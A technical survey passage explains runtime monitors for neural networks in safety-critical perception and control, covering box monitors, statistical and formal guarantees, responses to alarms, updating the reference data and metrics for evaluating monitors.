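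A box for $d$ neurons has $2^d$ corners, so the box for the 40 monitored neurons of the MNIST network has about 1.1 trillion. Even if each of the 60,000 training images occupied a different corner, only one corner in 18 million would contain training data.

Cheng and colleagues picked 1,000 empty corners that were far from all training data, took ten points from each, and fed them into the rest of the network. The network classified many of these points as digits with high confidence, so a confidence threshold behind the box monitor would have accepted them too.

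They then retrained only the layers after the monitored one, so that the network would give each digit a probability of about 0.1 at such points. The earlier layers stayed the same, so the box remained valid. Accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training set and stayed at about 98.8% on the test set. However, the sampled corners are a tiny share of the total. The points were activation vectors, not images, and it remains unclear how many of the empty corners an ordinary image could reach.

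An attacker can also craft inputs that fall inside a reference. Guérin and colleagues warn more generally that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

### Does certainty make certification easier?

Cheng and colleagues argued in 2018 that their monitor, whose reference is built from training data, gives a "sure guarantee", whereas other machine-learning methods make statistical claims. They wrote that in automated driving, the test data will very probably differ from what the car encounters on the road, so any probability measured on those data is hard to certify.

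One objection is that the guarantee doesn't cover what a safety case needs. According to *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a safety case normally has to show that the system's error rate within its specified conditions is below some limit. For this, the monitor should accept only inputs from inside those conditions, and the network's error rate on the accepted inputs has to be low enough, but the soundness argument establishes neither.

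The first requirement can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a car may be allowed to drive itself only in Munich, but a monitor is unlikely to distinguish pictures of Munich from pictures of other German cities. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise engineers to define the conditions by features visible in an image, such as the weather. They also propose statistical tests on data that include scenes from outside the ODD. A manufacturer could collect this data for a year while the system serves only as driver assistance, because owners use driver assistance in all kinds of situations.

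Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, go further. They call a deterministic guarantee that failures never occur "infeasible in practice", because the environment is too uncertain. Chih-Hong Cheng is an author of both this paper and the 2018 one. The two positions are compatible, since the 2018 guarantee concerns alarms and not failures, but the later paper asks for a statistical statement about the network and its monitor together:

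$$P(\text{err} \le \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

Here err is the error rate in operation, $\varepsilon$ the highest rate that is acceptable, and $\delta$ the risk that the statement is false. Bensalem and colleagues want to derive such a limit for each box from the known inputs that fall inside it, for example with Hoeffding's inequality. If $m$ independent test inputs fall into a box and the network is right about all of them, the inequality gives

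$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 1,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 4.8%. The inputs that shaped the box cannot count towards the 1,000, because engineers selected them for being classified correctly. A second limit would cover how often future inputs fall into any box. The paper leaves combining the two limits to future work.

Statistical guarantees hold only for the environment that supplied the data, a weakness the 2018 paper pointed out. For example, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proves that, with confidence $1 - \alpha$ over the choice of training data, a random run of the system in that environment is safe with probability at least $1 - \beta$.

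Very low failure rates are also out of reach for ordinary testing. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to plan the sample size, which gives about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ samples to certify a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed here, but even by an exact calculation, a developer would need 4.6 billion independent samples without a single failure.

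The 2018 argument is therefore correct about the monitor but supports few conclusions about the system. An assessor can check its three premises by inspecting the program and its data, without relying on any estimate, but needs other evidence to determine whether the network is safe when the monitor raises no alarm. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that assurance in safety-critical fields combines runtime monitoring with structured safety arguments, formal verification and human review.

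### Proving a property inside the box

A box can help prove that a network is safe if engineers can specify which outputs are unsafe. In formal verification, a program tries to prove that no input from a given set leads to an unsafe output. Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove, for instance, that Audi's waypoint network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.

Verification over all possible images always produced unrealistic counterexamples, such as images without texture. Network size was another obstacle. According to Bensalem and colleagues, methods that compute approximate bounds can handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern networks have millions.

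Cheng and colleagues therefore cut the network at the monitored layer $l$ and analysed only the part after it. The verification program searches for a vector $v$ such that

$$m_i \le v_i \le M_i \text{ for every neuron } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f^L(\ldots f^{l+1}(v)) \text{ is unsafe},$$

where $m_i$ and $M_i$ are the limits of the box. If no such vector exists, every input whose vector lies in the box leads to a safe output. The proof assumes that vectors stay in the box, and the monitor checks this assumption during operation. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

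Suppose the monitored layer has two neurons, with $v_1$ between 0 and 2 and $v_2$ between 1 and 3. The rest of the network computes $v_1 - v_2$, and an output above 1.5 is unsafe. The output is highest when $v_1$ is as high and $v_2$ as low as possible:

$$\max(v_1 - v_2) = 2 - 1 = 1 < 1.5$$

so no vector in the box is unsafe. In operation, three cases can arise:

| Vector | Output | Monitor | Meaning |
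|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | silent | The proof applies, even if no training input came near this corner. |
| (2.2, 1.5) | 0.7 | alarm | The output is safe, but the proof does not cover it. |
| (2.8, 1.1) | 1.7 | alarm | The output is unsafe. |

The absence of a warning now means more than the soundness argument alone could establish, and the empty corners do no harm for this property. The output can still be wrong in some other way. For example, a steering suggestion of 0.9 may satisfy the limit and still take the car out of its lane.

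Enlarging the box can reduce false alarms, but it can also make the proof fail. Engineers could raise the limit for $v_1$ to 2.5 and the proof would still succeed. At 2.6, the highest output would be 1.6 and the proof would fail.

The proof can also fail because the box is too coarse, so the Audi study also recorded differences between the values of neighbouring neurons. For example, a network might output −1 for each of the recorded vectors (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). With an unsafe limit of 0.5, the program would still find the counterexample (2, 1), which is inside the box. Adding the recorded difference as a constraint leaves −1 as the only possible output, so the proof succeeds. The monitor then has to check the differences too.

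The condition "the road bends to the right" also needs a formal definition, and nobody can write one in terms of pixels. Cheng and colleagues trained a small additional network to recognise the condition from the activations of the monitored layer. The proof considers only vectors for which this network detects a right bend, so it leaves out cases it should include if the network sometimes misses one. If $\gamma$ is the probability that the road bends right and the network misses it, the safety claim holds only with probability $1 - \gamma$, and so depends on a statistical estimate of $\gamma$.

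Using data from a section of the German A9 motorway, the team proved that, as long as the monitored assumption held, the network would not suggest steering to the far left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it would never suggest going straight on, and they suspected that this was mainly because of the network itself. For other conditions, such as vehicles in the adjacent lanes, the additional network performed little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information that had little to do with the route.

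An assessor also has to trust the verification program. Some verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check, but according to Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), these verifiers do not support the abstractions that make large networks practical to verify. Their paper, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, presents preliminary work on a way to combine proof production with abstraction.

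### Building in tolerance for small disturbances

Adding validation images to the reference had not removed enough false alarms on the race track. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* therefore builds the reference from ranges instead of single recorded values. Each range covers the values an activation could take if every input number changed by at most $\Delta$.

For example, a neuron computes $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - 3x_2)$, and a training input has $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. The recorded activation is 0.4. With $\Delta = 0.1$, $x_1$ can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, so the weighted sum lies between

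$$2(0.4) - 3(0.3) = -0.1 \quad \text{and} \quad 2(0.6) - 3(0.1) = 0.9.$$

After the ReLU, the activation can be anything from 0 to 0.9. A box monitor widens the neuron's range to include all of these values, and an on/off monitor allows the neuron to be either on or off.

This strengthens the soundness argument, since an alarm now proves that the new input differs from every training input by more than $\Delta$ in at least one coordinate. Because the tolerance applies to each coordinate separately, it covers a slight change in brightness but may not cover a shift of the whole picture by a few pixels, which can change many pixel values by more than $\Delta$.

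The program can carry such ranges from layer to layer, a method called interval bound propagation, but the ranges often become wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons both output $x$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that such an analysis can fail to prove a property that holds. A monitor with overly wide ranges keeps its guarantee but accepts more unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can use more precise shapes than intervals, or apply the disturbance at a later layer so that fewer layers widen the ranges.

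At ten images per second, the drop in the race track's false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125% would mean a false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of every 16.

The wider reference's effect on detection is hard to judge. For the same training data, it contains everything the original reference contained, so the monitor can miss inputs that the original monitor would have detected, but it cannot detect any that the original would have missed. The paper states that detection stayed about the same, but it gives no rates and describes the evaluation as preliminary.

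### Monitors of a stated property

When engineers can write down which states are unsafe, a monitor can check that property directly and needs no record of familiar inputs. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, apply this to controllers, for example one that steers a satellite towards another. A certificate is a function $B$ that gives each state $x$ of the system a number and meets three conditions:

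- $B(x) \ge 0$ in every starting state.
- $B(x) < 0$ in every unsafe state.
- Wherever $B(x) \ge 0$, the rate of change satisfies $\dot{B}(x) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$.

The third condition lets $B$ fall only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so $B$ never becomes negative. If all three conditions hold everywhere, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

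Researchers often train a neural network to serve as $B$, and a trained certificate may violate the conditions at some states. Checking all states in advance takes a lot of computation. A grid with 100 values for each of the six numbers that describe the satellite's relative position and velocity has $10^{12}$ points, whereas checking a single flight path requires about 100.

The monitor therefore checks only the states that the satellite could reach soon. At each step, it computes a region that contains every position and velocity possible within a certain time, given the thrust limits, and verifies the certificate there. The certificate is a ReLU network, so it is linear wherever the same units are active, and the check reduces to sets of linear inequalities. The monitor does not need access to the controller.

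Henzinger and colleagues prove that if this monitor reports no problem, the certificate's conditions have held so far and will hold for a further time $h$. The proof requires that the predicted region contains the future path, the verifier is correct, and each check finishes before the next observation. The region has to extend two observation intervals beyond $h$, because each result arrives one interval late and must remain valid until the next result.

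A reference built from training data gives certainty only about alarms. The certificate monitor instead gives certainty when it raises no alarm, and its alarms may be false because the predicted region includes states that the satellite will never visit.

In the tests, verifying the smallest certificate in advance took 50 seconds, and verifying one with eight layers of 16 neurons had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, with a control interval of 100 milliseconds. The proof requires every check to meet the deadline, which these averages do not establish, and checks take longer near the edge of the certified region. For a 16-layer certificate known to be faulty, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 flights when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead.

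The method depends on a model of the satellite's motion, accurate measurements of its state and a written definition of "unsafe". If a neural network estimated the position from camera images, the proof would hold only while those estimates were accurate, and the certificate monitor could not check them.

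## The check during operation and the response to an alarm

The monitor has to finish its check before the rest of the system acts on the network's output. The system also needs a safer action to take when the monitor raises an alarm.

### One frame from camera to response

Suppose a car's camera delivers ten frames a second. For each frame, the third phase runs as follows:

1. The software turns the camera signal into a digital image and prepares it for the network, for example by removing noise. Engineers must have prepared the recorded images in the same way, or familiar scenes will produce unfamiliar activations.
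2. The network computes its answer, and the monitor compares the activations of the monitored layer with the reference for the class that the network chose.
3. The monitor returns its verdict (acceptance, an alarm or, with some references, "uncertain"), and the control software either uses the answer or starts a response.

An object detector often draws several overlapping boxes around one object. The software keeps the one with the highest score, so the monitor has to check only the boxes that remain.

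For the comparison in step 2, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, use a distance instead of the yes-or-no test of their earlier box monitor. They cluster the recorded vectors of a class as before. For a cluster with centre $c$ and a surrounding box that extends $r_i$ to each side for neuron $i$, the distance of a new vector $p$ is

$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{|c_i - p_i|}{r_i}$$

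and the distance to the class is the smallest distance to any of its clusters. The monitor raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1 for every class.

In the two-neuron example of Wu and colleagues, the low group is centred at (0.15, 0.112) and extends 0.072 and 0.05 to each side. The new vector (0.14, 0.13) is at a distance of 0.36 from this group, so the monitor accepts it. The vector (0.58, 0.56) is at a distance of 3.2 from the high group and 9.0 from the low group, so the monitor raises an alarm. The two small boxes gave the same results, but the distance also shows how clearly each vector falls inside or outside a group.

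At ten frames a second, the network and the monitor together have 100 milliseconds to process each frame. Boxes, on/off patterns and the classifiers for missed objects all took less than that in the tests described earlier. The Mahalanobis method takes up to 217 milliseconds per image, so its result could arrive more than two frames late on the same hardware.

Memory is a problem mainly for decision diagrams and for references that store every recorded vector. A box for 84 neurons takes less than a kilobyte.

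### Reaction time

Many systems wait for several suspicious frames before they respond, so a fast check does not guarantee a fast reaction. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues point out that the time between the start of an error and its detection is what matters. They give the example of a car that keeps missing an object until the monitor triggers full braking.

At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the car travels 2 metres per frame. If it waits for five suspicious frames before braking, it travels 10 metres in that half second. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. With a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, it stops 5 metres short if it brakes at once. After waiting for five frames, it has only 20 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 9 metres a second (32 km/h).

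### Single frames or several

The system waits because single-frame alarms are often false. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every ten seconds on average. If frames were independent, five false alarms in a row would occur about once in 30 years of driving.

But successive frames are nearly identical, so whatever caused a false alarm in one is probably still there in the next. Suppose the overall rate is still 1%, but a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the following frame. False alarms would come in runs, one every 100 seconds on average, and about two thirds of these runs would last at least five frames. The car would still brake needlessly every two and a half minutes on average. Waiting filters out false alarms caused by brief disturbances, such as a flash of sunlight, but hardly helps with those caused by an unusual lorry that stays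 in view.

Waiting also makes the monitor miss more errors. If it has a 70% chance of detecting a wrong answer in each frame, independently of the other frames, it has only a 17% chance of detecting five in a row. A rule that requires alarms in only three of the last five frames has an 84% chance of responding within five wrong frames, and it can respond after the third, when the car has travelled 6 metres. With independent false alarms at a rate of 1%, only about one group of five frames in 100,000 would contain three or more.

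A sensible compromise is to wait longer before a stronger response. The car can coast after one suspicious frame, since coasting unnecessarily does little harm, and brake hard only if the alarms continue. Monitors that check consistency over time cannot raise an alarm after a single frame, because they need at least two.

### Monitors in series

Different monitors detect different problems, so engineers often use more than one. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues arranged three in series. The first checks the operational design domain (ODD), and the second checks simple image properties to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The network then runs, and the third, a box monitor, checks its activations for signs that the input is out of model scope (OMS).

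The first two checks do not need the network, so they can reject an image before the network runs. The ODD check comes first because Dario and colleagues treat the training distribution as part of the ODD. They also found that the OMS check was less effective on badly degraded images, since the degradation affects the activations the check uses, so they prefer to remove such images before that check.

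The order in which the monitors run affects how much computation the system saves and which monitor reports the problem. It does not change which images the system rejects, because one rejection is enough. The report can help in choosing a response, since a position outside the approach cone needs a different correction from a dirty lens.

False alarms therefore add up across monitors, as they do across the neurons of a three-sigma monitor. If three monitors each reject 5% of the inputs that the network handles correctly, and do so independently, the series rejects

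$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14.3\%$$

of them. In the runway study, the series wrongly rejected 31.1% of all test images, although no single monitor wrongly rejected more than 15.9%.

Engineers can compensate by making each monitor less strict. For three independent monitors in series to reject only 5% of the correct cases overall, each may reject only about 1.7%. Each monitor will then miss more errors than it would if it were used alone with a 5% limit.

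### Voting and weighing

Under a majority vote, the system responds only if at least two of three monitors raise an alarm. With the same independent false-alarm rate of 5% per monitor, the combined rate falls to 0.7%. If each monitor independently detects 60% of the errors, the majority vote detects 65%, compared with 94% for the series.

Voting suits monitors that check for the same problem in different ways. It would be a mistake in the runway system, where only the ODD check can detect that the aircraft is too far to one side. The other two checks might classify the image and the activations as normal and outvote the ODD check.

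Ferreira and colleagues describe a method that weights each model's vote by its past performance instead of counting all votes equally. A related option is to train a second model on the monitors' scores, so that it learns how much weight to give each one. Two mildly suspicious scores can then cause an alarm together even if neither would alone. But the second model needs labelled examples of errors, and if these don't include a certain kind of failure, the model may give little weight to the only monitor that detects that failure.

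Some combinations use quite different kinds of evidence. Ferreira and colleagues report that Cofer and colleagues protected an aircraft-taxiing system with four monitors that used other sensors, conventional computer vision and image reconstruction. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* combines statistical analysis with a monitor for temporal and probabilistic properties, and applies both to a network that tracks a centreline.

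### What the system can do after an alarm

Ferreira and colleagues note that studies of neural-network monitors usually treat the alarm as a simple flag and do not investigate what should happen after it.

The simplest response is to discard the output and continue with the previous estimate. This works for a frame or two, but after half a second the estimate is off by 10 metres. Discarding the output also doesn't help when a monitor signals that the detector has probably missed a pedestrian, because it doesn't reveal where the pedestrian is.

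The system may be able to get a better answer. It can use a backup sensor if the camera is faulty, or examine a doubtful part of the scene at higher resolution, which may take too much time or energy for every frame. It can also repair the image, for example by removing haze or filling in damaged pixels, and run the network again. Repair requires knowing what is wrong with the image, and the monitor should check the new answer too. Sometimes a less specific answer is enough. If the network cannot distinguish between "car" and "truck", Ferreira and colleagues suggest it could report "vehicle". None of these methods helps if the object belongs to no class the network has learned.

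Another response is to switch to a simpler, safe controller. In the neural simplex architecture, as Ferreira and colleagues describe it, this happens when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour by the learned controller that normally drives the system. The approach is difficult to transfer to perception, because the simple controller also needs the obstacles' positions. If only a neural network can find pedestrians in the camera image, a controller that does not use the network cannot avoid them.

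Systems that depend on cameras therefore often hand control to a person or make an emergency stop. A handover is dangerous when the situation requires a fast reaction. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels 100 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to understand the scene. Earlier warning would help. Ferreira and colleagues describe a method by Kuhn and colleagues that learns from the events before previous handovers to predict the next one. An emergency stop is reasonable for a taxiing aircraft but may cause a collision on a motorway.

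The right response to an alarm also depends on the situation. In a driving study that Ferreira and colleagues summarise, errors in obstacle detection were a threat only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. A system that takes speed and distance into account can safely ignore some alarms, which makes false alarms less disruptive.

### Widening the safety margin

Switching to another controller is all or nothing, and it may happen too late. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) instead makes a robot act more cautiously as its perception becomes more uncertain. It uses a safety filter, a program that corrects the controller's commands before the robot carries them out.

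Like the certificate for the satellite controller, the filter relies on a function $h$ that must not become negative. In their experiments, $h$ is negative when the robot points at an obstacle. For each command, the filter finds the closest command $u$ that satisfies

$$\dot{h}(\hat{x}, u) - \varepsilon(y)\,(L_1 + L_2 \|u\|) \ge -\kappa(h(\hat{x})).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the state the network estimates from the sensor reading $y$, and $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under the command. The function $\kappa$ limits how fast $h$ may fall, as $\alpha$ did for the certificate. The constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ describe how much an error in the estimated state can affect the condition. The margin $\varepsilon(y)$ is the size of error the filter allows for.

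A fixed margin would be too small for unfamiliar inputs or too large for familiar ones. Yun and Azizan therefore calculate it in three steps:

1. They run the network on familiar data with known states and divide each estimation error by the network's uncertainty score for that input.
2. They take the largest of these ratios, after removing inputs with unusually high or low scores. A score close to zero would otherwise make the ratio enormous.
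3. In operation, they multiply this ratio by the uncertainty score of the new input.

Suppose the largest ratio for a single estimated distance is 0.5 metres per unit of uncertainty. A familiar input with a score of 0.2 gets a margin of 0.1 metres, and an unfamiliar one with a score of 3 gets 1.5 metres. The calculation doesn't require the true states during operation.

The filter was tested on a simulated small racing car that used lidar to avoid one stationary obstacle. The network had been trained on small circular obstacles, but the test used much larger squares, triangles and stars. The uncertainty score came either from SCOD, which compares the network's sensitivity to a new input with its sensitivity to the training data, or from disagreement within an ensemble of networks. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

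| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for perception errors | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin based on SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin based on an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was slightly better than SCOD at distinguishing unfamiliar inputs, but it left the car stuck in two thirds of the runs because its score rose so sharply on unfamiliar obstacles that the margin became too wide. So a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs better can make the whole system worse if the response is proportional to its score. The result also depends on how many outliers the second step of the calculation keeps. When Yun and Azizan kept almost all of them, the SCOD version reached the goal in only 28.3% of runs.

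In another simulation, a four-legged robot relied on a camera in simulated fog while its controller steered it towards an obstacle. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in none with either margin. It had no goal to reach, so the test did not measure how much the extra caution would hinder useful work.

The method does not guarantee safety. With SCOD, the calculated range contained the car's true distance from the obstacle in only about 21% of cases, so the margin was often smaller than the actual error, though no collision followed. Yun and Azizan claim only empirical assurance, which they say depends on how reliably the uncertainty score rises on unfamiliar inputs. If the network is wrong and the score stays low, the margin stays narrow.

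### When no safe fallback exists

If the margin becomes large enough, no command satisfies the safety filter's condition, not even standing still. Yun and Azizan let the filter violate the condition in such cases, at a heavy penalty, so that it always returns a command and the program keeps running, but that command is not guaranteed to be safe.

A similar problem arises for a car on a motorway that can respond to an alarm only by braking hard. Suppose one alarm in three is correct, as with the on/off monitor for digits at a radius of 2. Even if braking always prevents the harm from a real error, it is worthwhile only if that harm is more than three times the expected harm from braking. Otherwise it is better to ignore the alarm, and the monitor has no immediate use.

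Engineers therefore have to plan the fallback before they choose the monitor. One option is to restrict the conditions of use so that stopping is always possible. If the car can rely on its view for 30 metres, needs half a second to confirm an alarm and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{16} \le 30$$

which gives about 18 metres a second, or 66 km/h. With single-frame alarms that take a tenth of a second, the limit rises to about 76 km/h. A slow shuttle on a private road can meet such a limit easily. On a motorway, stopping in the lane may be dangerous at any speed, and Ferreira and colleagues consider ways of bringing complex systems back to safety an important problem that has received too little attention.

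### Keeping the reference current

Frequent alarms suggest that conditions have changed. If a monitor flagged 1% of frames in validation and flags 4% over several weeks of driving, the cause might be a new season, an ageing camera or a region with unfamiliar road signs. Someone has to look at the flagged frames to find out which. The monitor's reference then needs updating, and if the network handles the flagged frames incorrectly, it needs retraining as well.

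Manufacturers commonly store large numbers of frames during operation and label them later by hand, with other sensors or with other machine-learning models. Ferreira and colleagues expect long-term safety benefits from adding flagged frames to the training data. But flagged frames alone include none of the errors the monitor missed, so engineers also need a random sample of accepted frames.

Lukina and colleagues do the update while the system is running, a method they call active monitoring. When the monitor rejects an image, a person supplies the correct label, and the program adds the image to its data.

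If the label matches the network's answer, the alarm was false. Once the share of correct alarms falls below 90%, the program moves the cluster centres to fit the new data and raises the threshold $d^*$ for the class to

$$d^* + (d - d^*) \cdot \frac{s^*}{s}$$

where $d$ is the distance of the rejected input, $s$ the number of images of the class in the data and $s^*$ the number needed to learn a new class. For the digits, $s^*$ is 300. A false alarm at a distance of 1.8 raises the threshold from 1 to 1.04 if the class has 6,000 images, but to 1.75 if it has only 320.

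If the label differs from the network's answer, the alarm was correct. Once the program has collected enough images of a new class, it replaces the last layer of a copy of the network, trains the copy to recognise the new class as well, and extends the monitor. The copy supports the monitoring and is not meant to replace the original network.

In the tests, the networks were initially trained on about half the classes. The person could label only a limited number of images, usually 5% of the data set. The next table compares the distance monitor, the box monitor and a confidence threshold of 0.9, all used in the same updating procedure. Its last two columns compare the updated network with one trained on all classes from the start. EMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits.

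| Data set | Correct alarms: distance | Correct alarms: boxes | Correct alarms: confidence | Accuracy, updated | Accuracy, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% | 60% | 71% | 97% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74% | 54% | 70% | 79% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% | 53% | 54% | 79% |
| Traffic signs | 67% | 70% | 75% | 87% | 88% |
| EMNIST | 81% | 71% | 69% | 71% | 86% |

The distance monitor's alarms were the most reliable on four of the five data sets, but the network did not always learn more with them. On EMNIST, it learned all 47 classes with the box monitor but only 42 with the distance monitor, because a monitor that raises fewer alarms also collects fewer examples. The test conditions were also favourable, because about half the inputs initially belonged to unknown classes. Even random alarms would have been correct about half the time at the start. On a road where new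 kinds of object are rare, a far larger share of the alarms would be false.

The procedure is also too slow to use in a moving car. At ten frames a second, labelling 5% of the frames would require one label every two seconds. Retraining the network took between 19 seconds and 6 minutes on average, depending on the data set, and rebuilding the monitor took between 45 seconds and 41 minutes. Lukina and colleagues acknowledge that time-critical systems would have to postpone these steps.

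Every update can also bring bad data into the reference. If a person wrongly confirms that a truck is a car, the monitor may then accept similar trucks as cars. The feature vector of a single mislabeled image can permanently enlarge a plain box. In the method of Lukina and colleagues, such a vector has little effect on a class with thousands of images but can nearly double the threshold of a newly learned class. An attacker who can get inputs into the update could exploit this. If a model produces the labels automatically, its mistakes also enter the reference.

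The damage may go unnoticed, because the program measures its performance only on inputs that the monitor rejected. Each adjustment raises the threshold, so the monitor accepts more errors, which never reach the person who labels the inputs. The share of correct alarms can therefore improve while the monitor misses more errors. Engineers can guard against this by testing each new reference on a fixed set of known errors before deploying it, and by keeping the old version in case the new one detects fewer of them. They also have to repeat any proof that relied on the old limits.

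## How monitors are tested and what the tests show

To test a monitor, researchers run it on labelled images and count how many of its alarms were right. Many count an alarm as right if the image was out-of-distribution (OOD), while others do so only if the network's answer was wrong. The same monitor can do well by one rule and badly by the other.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch the network's errors. A monitor is meant to stop wrong answers, and the unfamiliarity of an input is only a proxy for them. Researchers don't need that proxy in tests, because they can use any labelled test set to check directly where the network is wrong. They also have to choose which inputs count as familiar, as the brightened CIFAR-10 photographs showed.

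The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as familiar data, and paired each dataset with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained classes that the network had not learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead a network. Using two network architectures with each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

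Researchers first simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejected every OOD image and accepted every other image. When the OOD images showed classes the network had not been trained on, every image the detector rejected was one the network misclassified, because the network could not output the correct class. But in the median scenario the detector caught less than 93% of the errors, because it accepted every in-distribution image that the network misclassified. With altered and adversarial images, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

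Even 93% is misleadingly high, because it depends on how many unknown objects the test contains. Suppose a network classifies 93.7% of familiar images correctly, as the CIFAR-10 network did. In a test with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unknown images, it makes 630 errors on the familiar images and gets all the unknown ones wrong, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If only one image in a hundred is unknown, the same detector catches about 14%.

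The team then compared six monitors, including a box monitor, the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax confidence score. The ranking depended on the rule. The box monitor caught the largest share of the network's errors but not the largest share of the OOD images. The other five monitors need an alarm threshold, and the team gave each one the threshold that produced its best result. This weakens the comparison because an engineer in the field could not choose thresholds that way.

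A smaller experiment supports the practice of leaving misclassified training images out of the reference. Leaving them out raised the share of errors that a simple box monitor caught from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but it was consistent enough across the 54 scenarios that it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, also counts only the network's errors.

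### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs anyway

The main opposing argument comes from safety engineering. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that every safety claim is conditional on the operational design domain (ODD). Their example is a sign detector in a car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The detector may identify the sign correctly, but none of the manufacturer's evidence covers the case, so a cautious engineer would reject the answer.

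This argument is strong for inputs from outside the ODD but weaker for unfamiliar inputs inside it, such as a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images. The manufacturer has promised that the system works throughout the ODD, so each needless rejection there partly breaks that promise.

Dario and colleagues argue that a monitor can reject most images with heavy noise or fog as a precaution, because such conditions are rare and little is lost. This holds only if the monitor does not also reject ordinary images, but their own check for unusual images did.

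Ferreira and colleagues combine the two views. They propose testing how well monitors catch wrong predictions, using data that include every threat a safety analysis has identified, because a monitor may do this well in one condition and badly in another. Guérin's team also recommends adding OOD images to error-based tests, which researchers rarely do.

### Detection metrics

Suppose a network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test images. A monitor raises 150 alarms, 60 of them on wrong answers and 90 on correct ones. The usual metrics are:

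- Recall, the share of errors that the monitor catches: 60/100 = 60%.
- Precision, the share of alarms that are correct: 60/150 = 40%.
- False-positive rate, the share of correct answers that the monitor rejects: 90/900 = 10%.
- F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$: 0.48.

In an OOD test, the same formulas apply with "unfamiliar image" in place of "wrong answer".

All four depend on the alarm threshold. The AUROC avoids this by comparing the scores of errors and correct cases directly, but it also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of all correct answers. OOD studies often add the FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass, so a lower value is better.

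### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

None of these metrics describes what happens to the car or aircraft. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that can. They give each prediction a safety score $R^S$ for the events that follow it and a mission score $R^M$ for the progress the system makes. With $f$ for the network, $m$ for the monitor and $f^*$ for an imaginary network that is always right, the measures are averages over all inputs:

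$$SG = \text{avg}\,(R^S_{f,m} - R^S_f), \quad RH = \text{avg}\,(R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{f,m}), \quad AC = \text{avg}\,(R^M_f - R^M_{f,m})$$

Safety gain ($SG$) is the danger the monitor removes, residual hazard ($RH$) is the danger that remains, and availability cost ($AC$) is the useful work the system loses. $SG$ and $RH$ add up to the danger without a monitor.

In the simplest version, all errors count as equally dangerous and all rejected correct answers as equal losses. Each measure is then a share of all images. In the example above, the safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04 and the availability cost is 0.09. The recall is the safety gain divided by the error rate, and the false-positive rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct answers.

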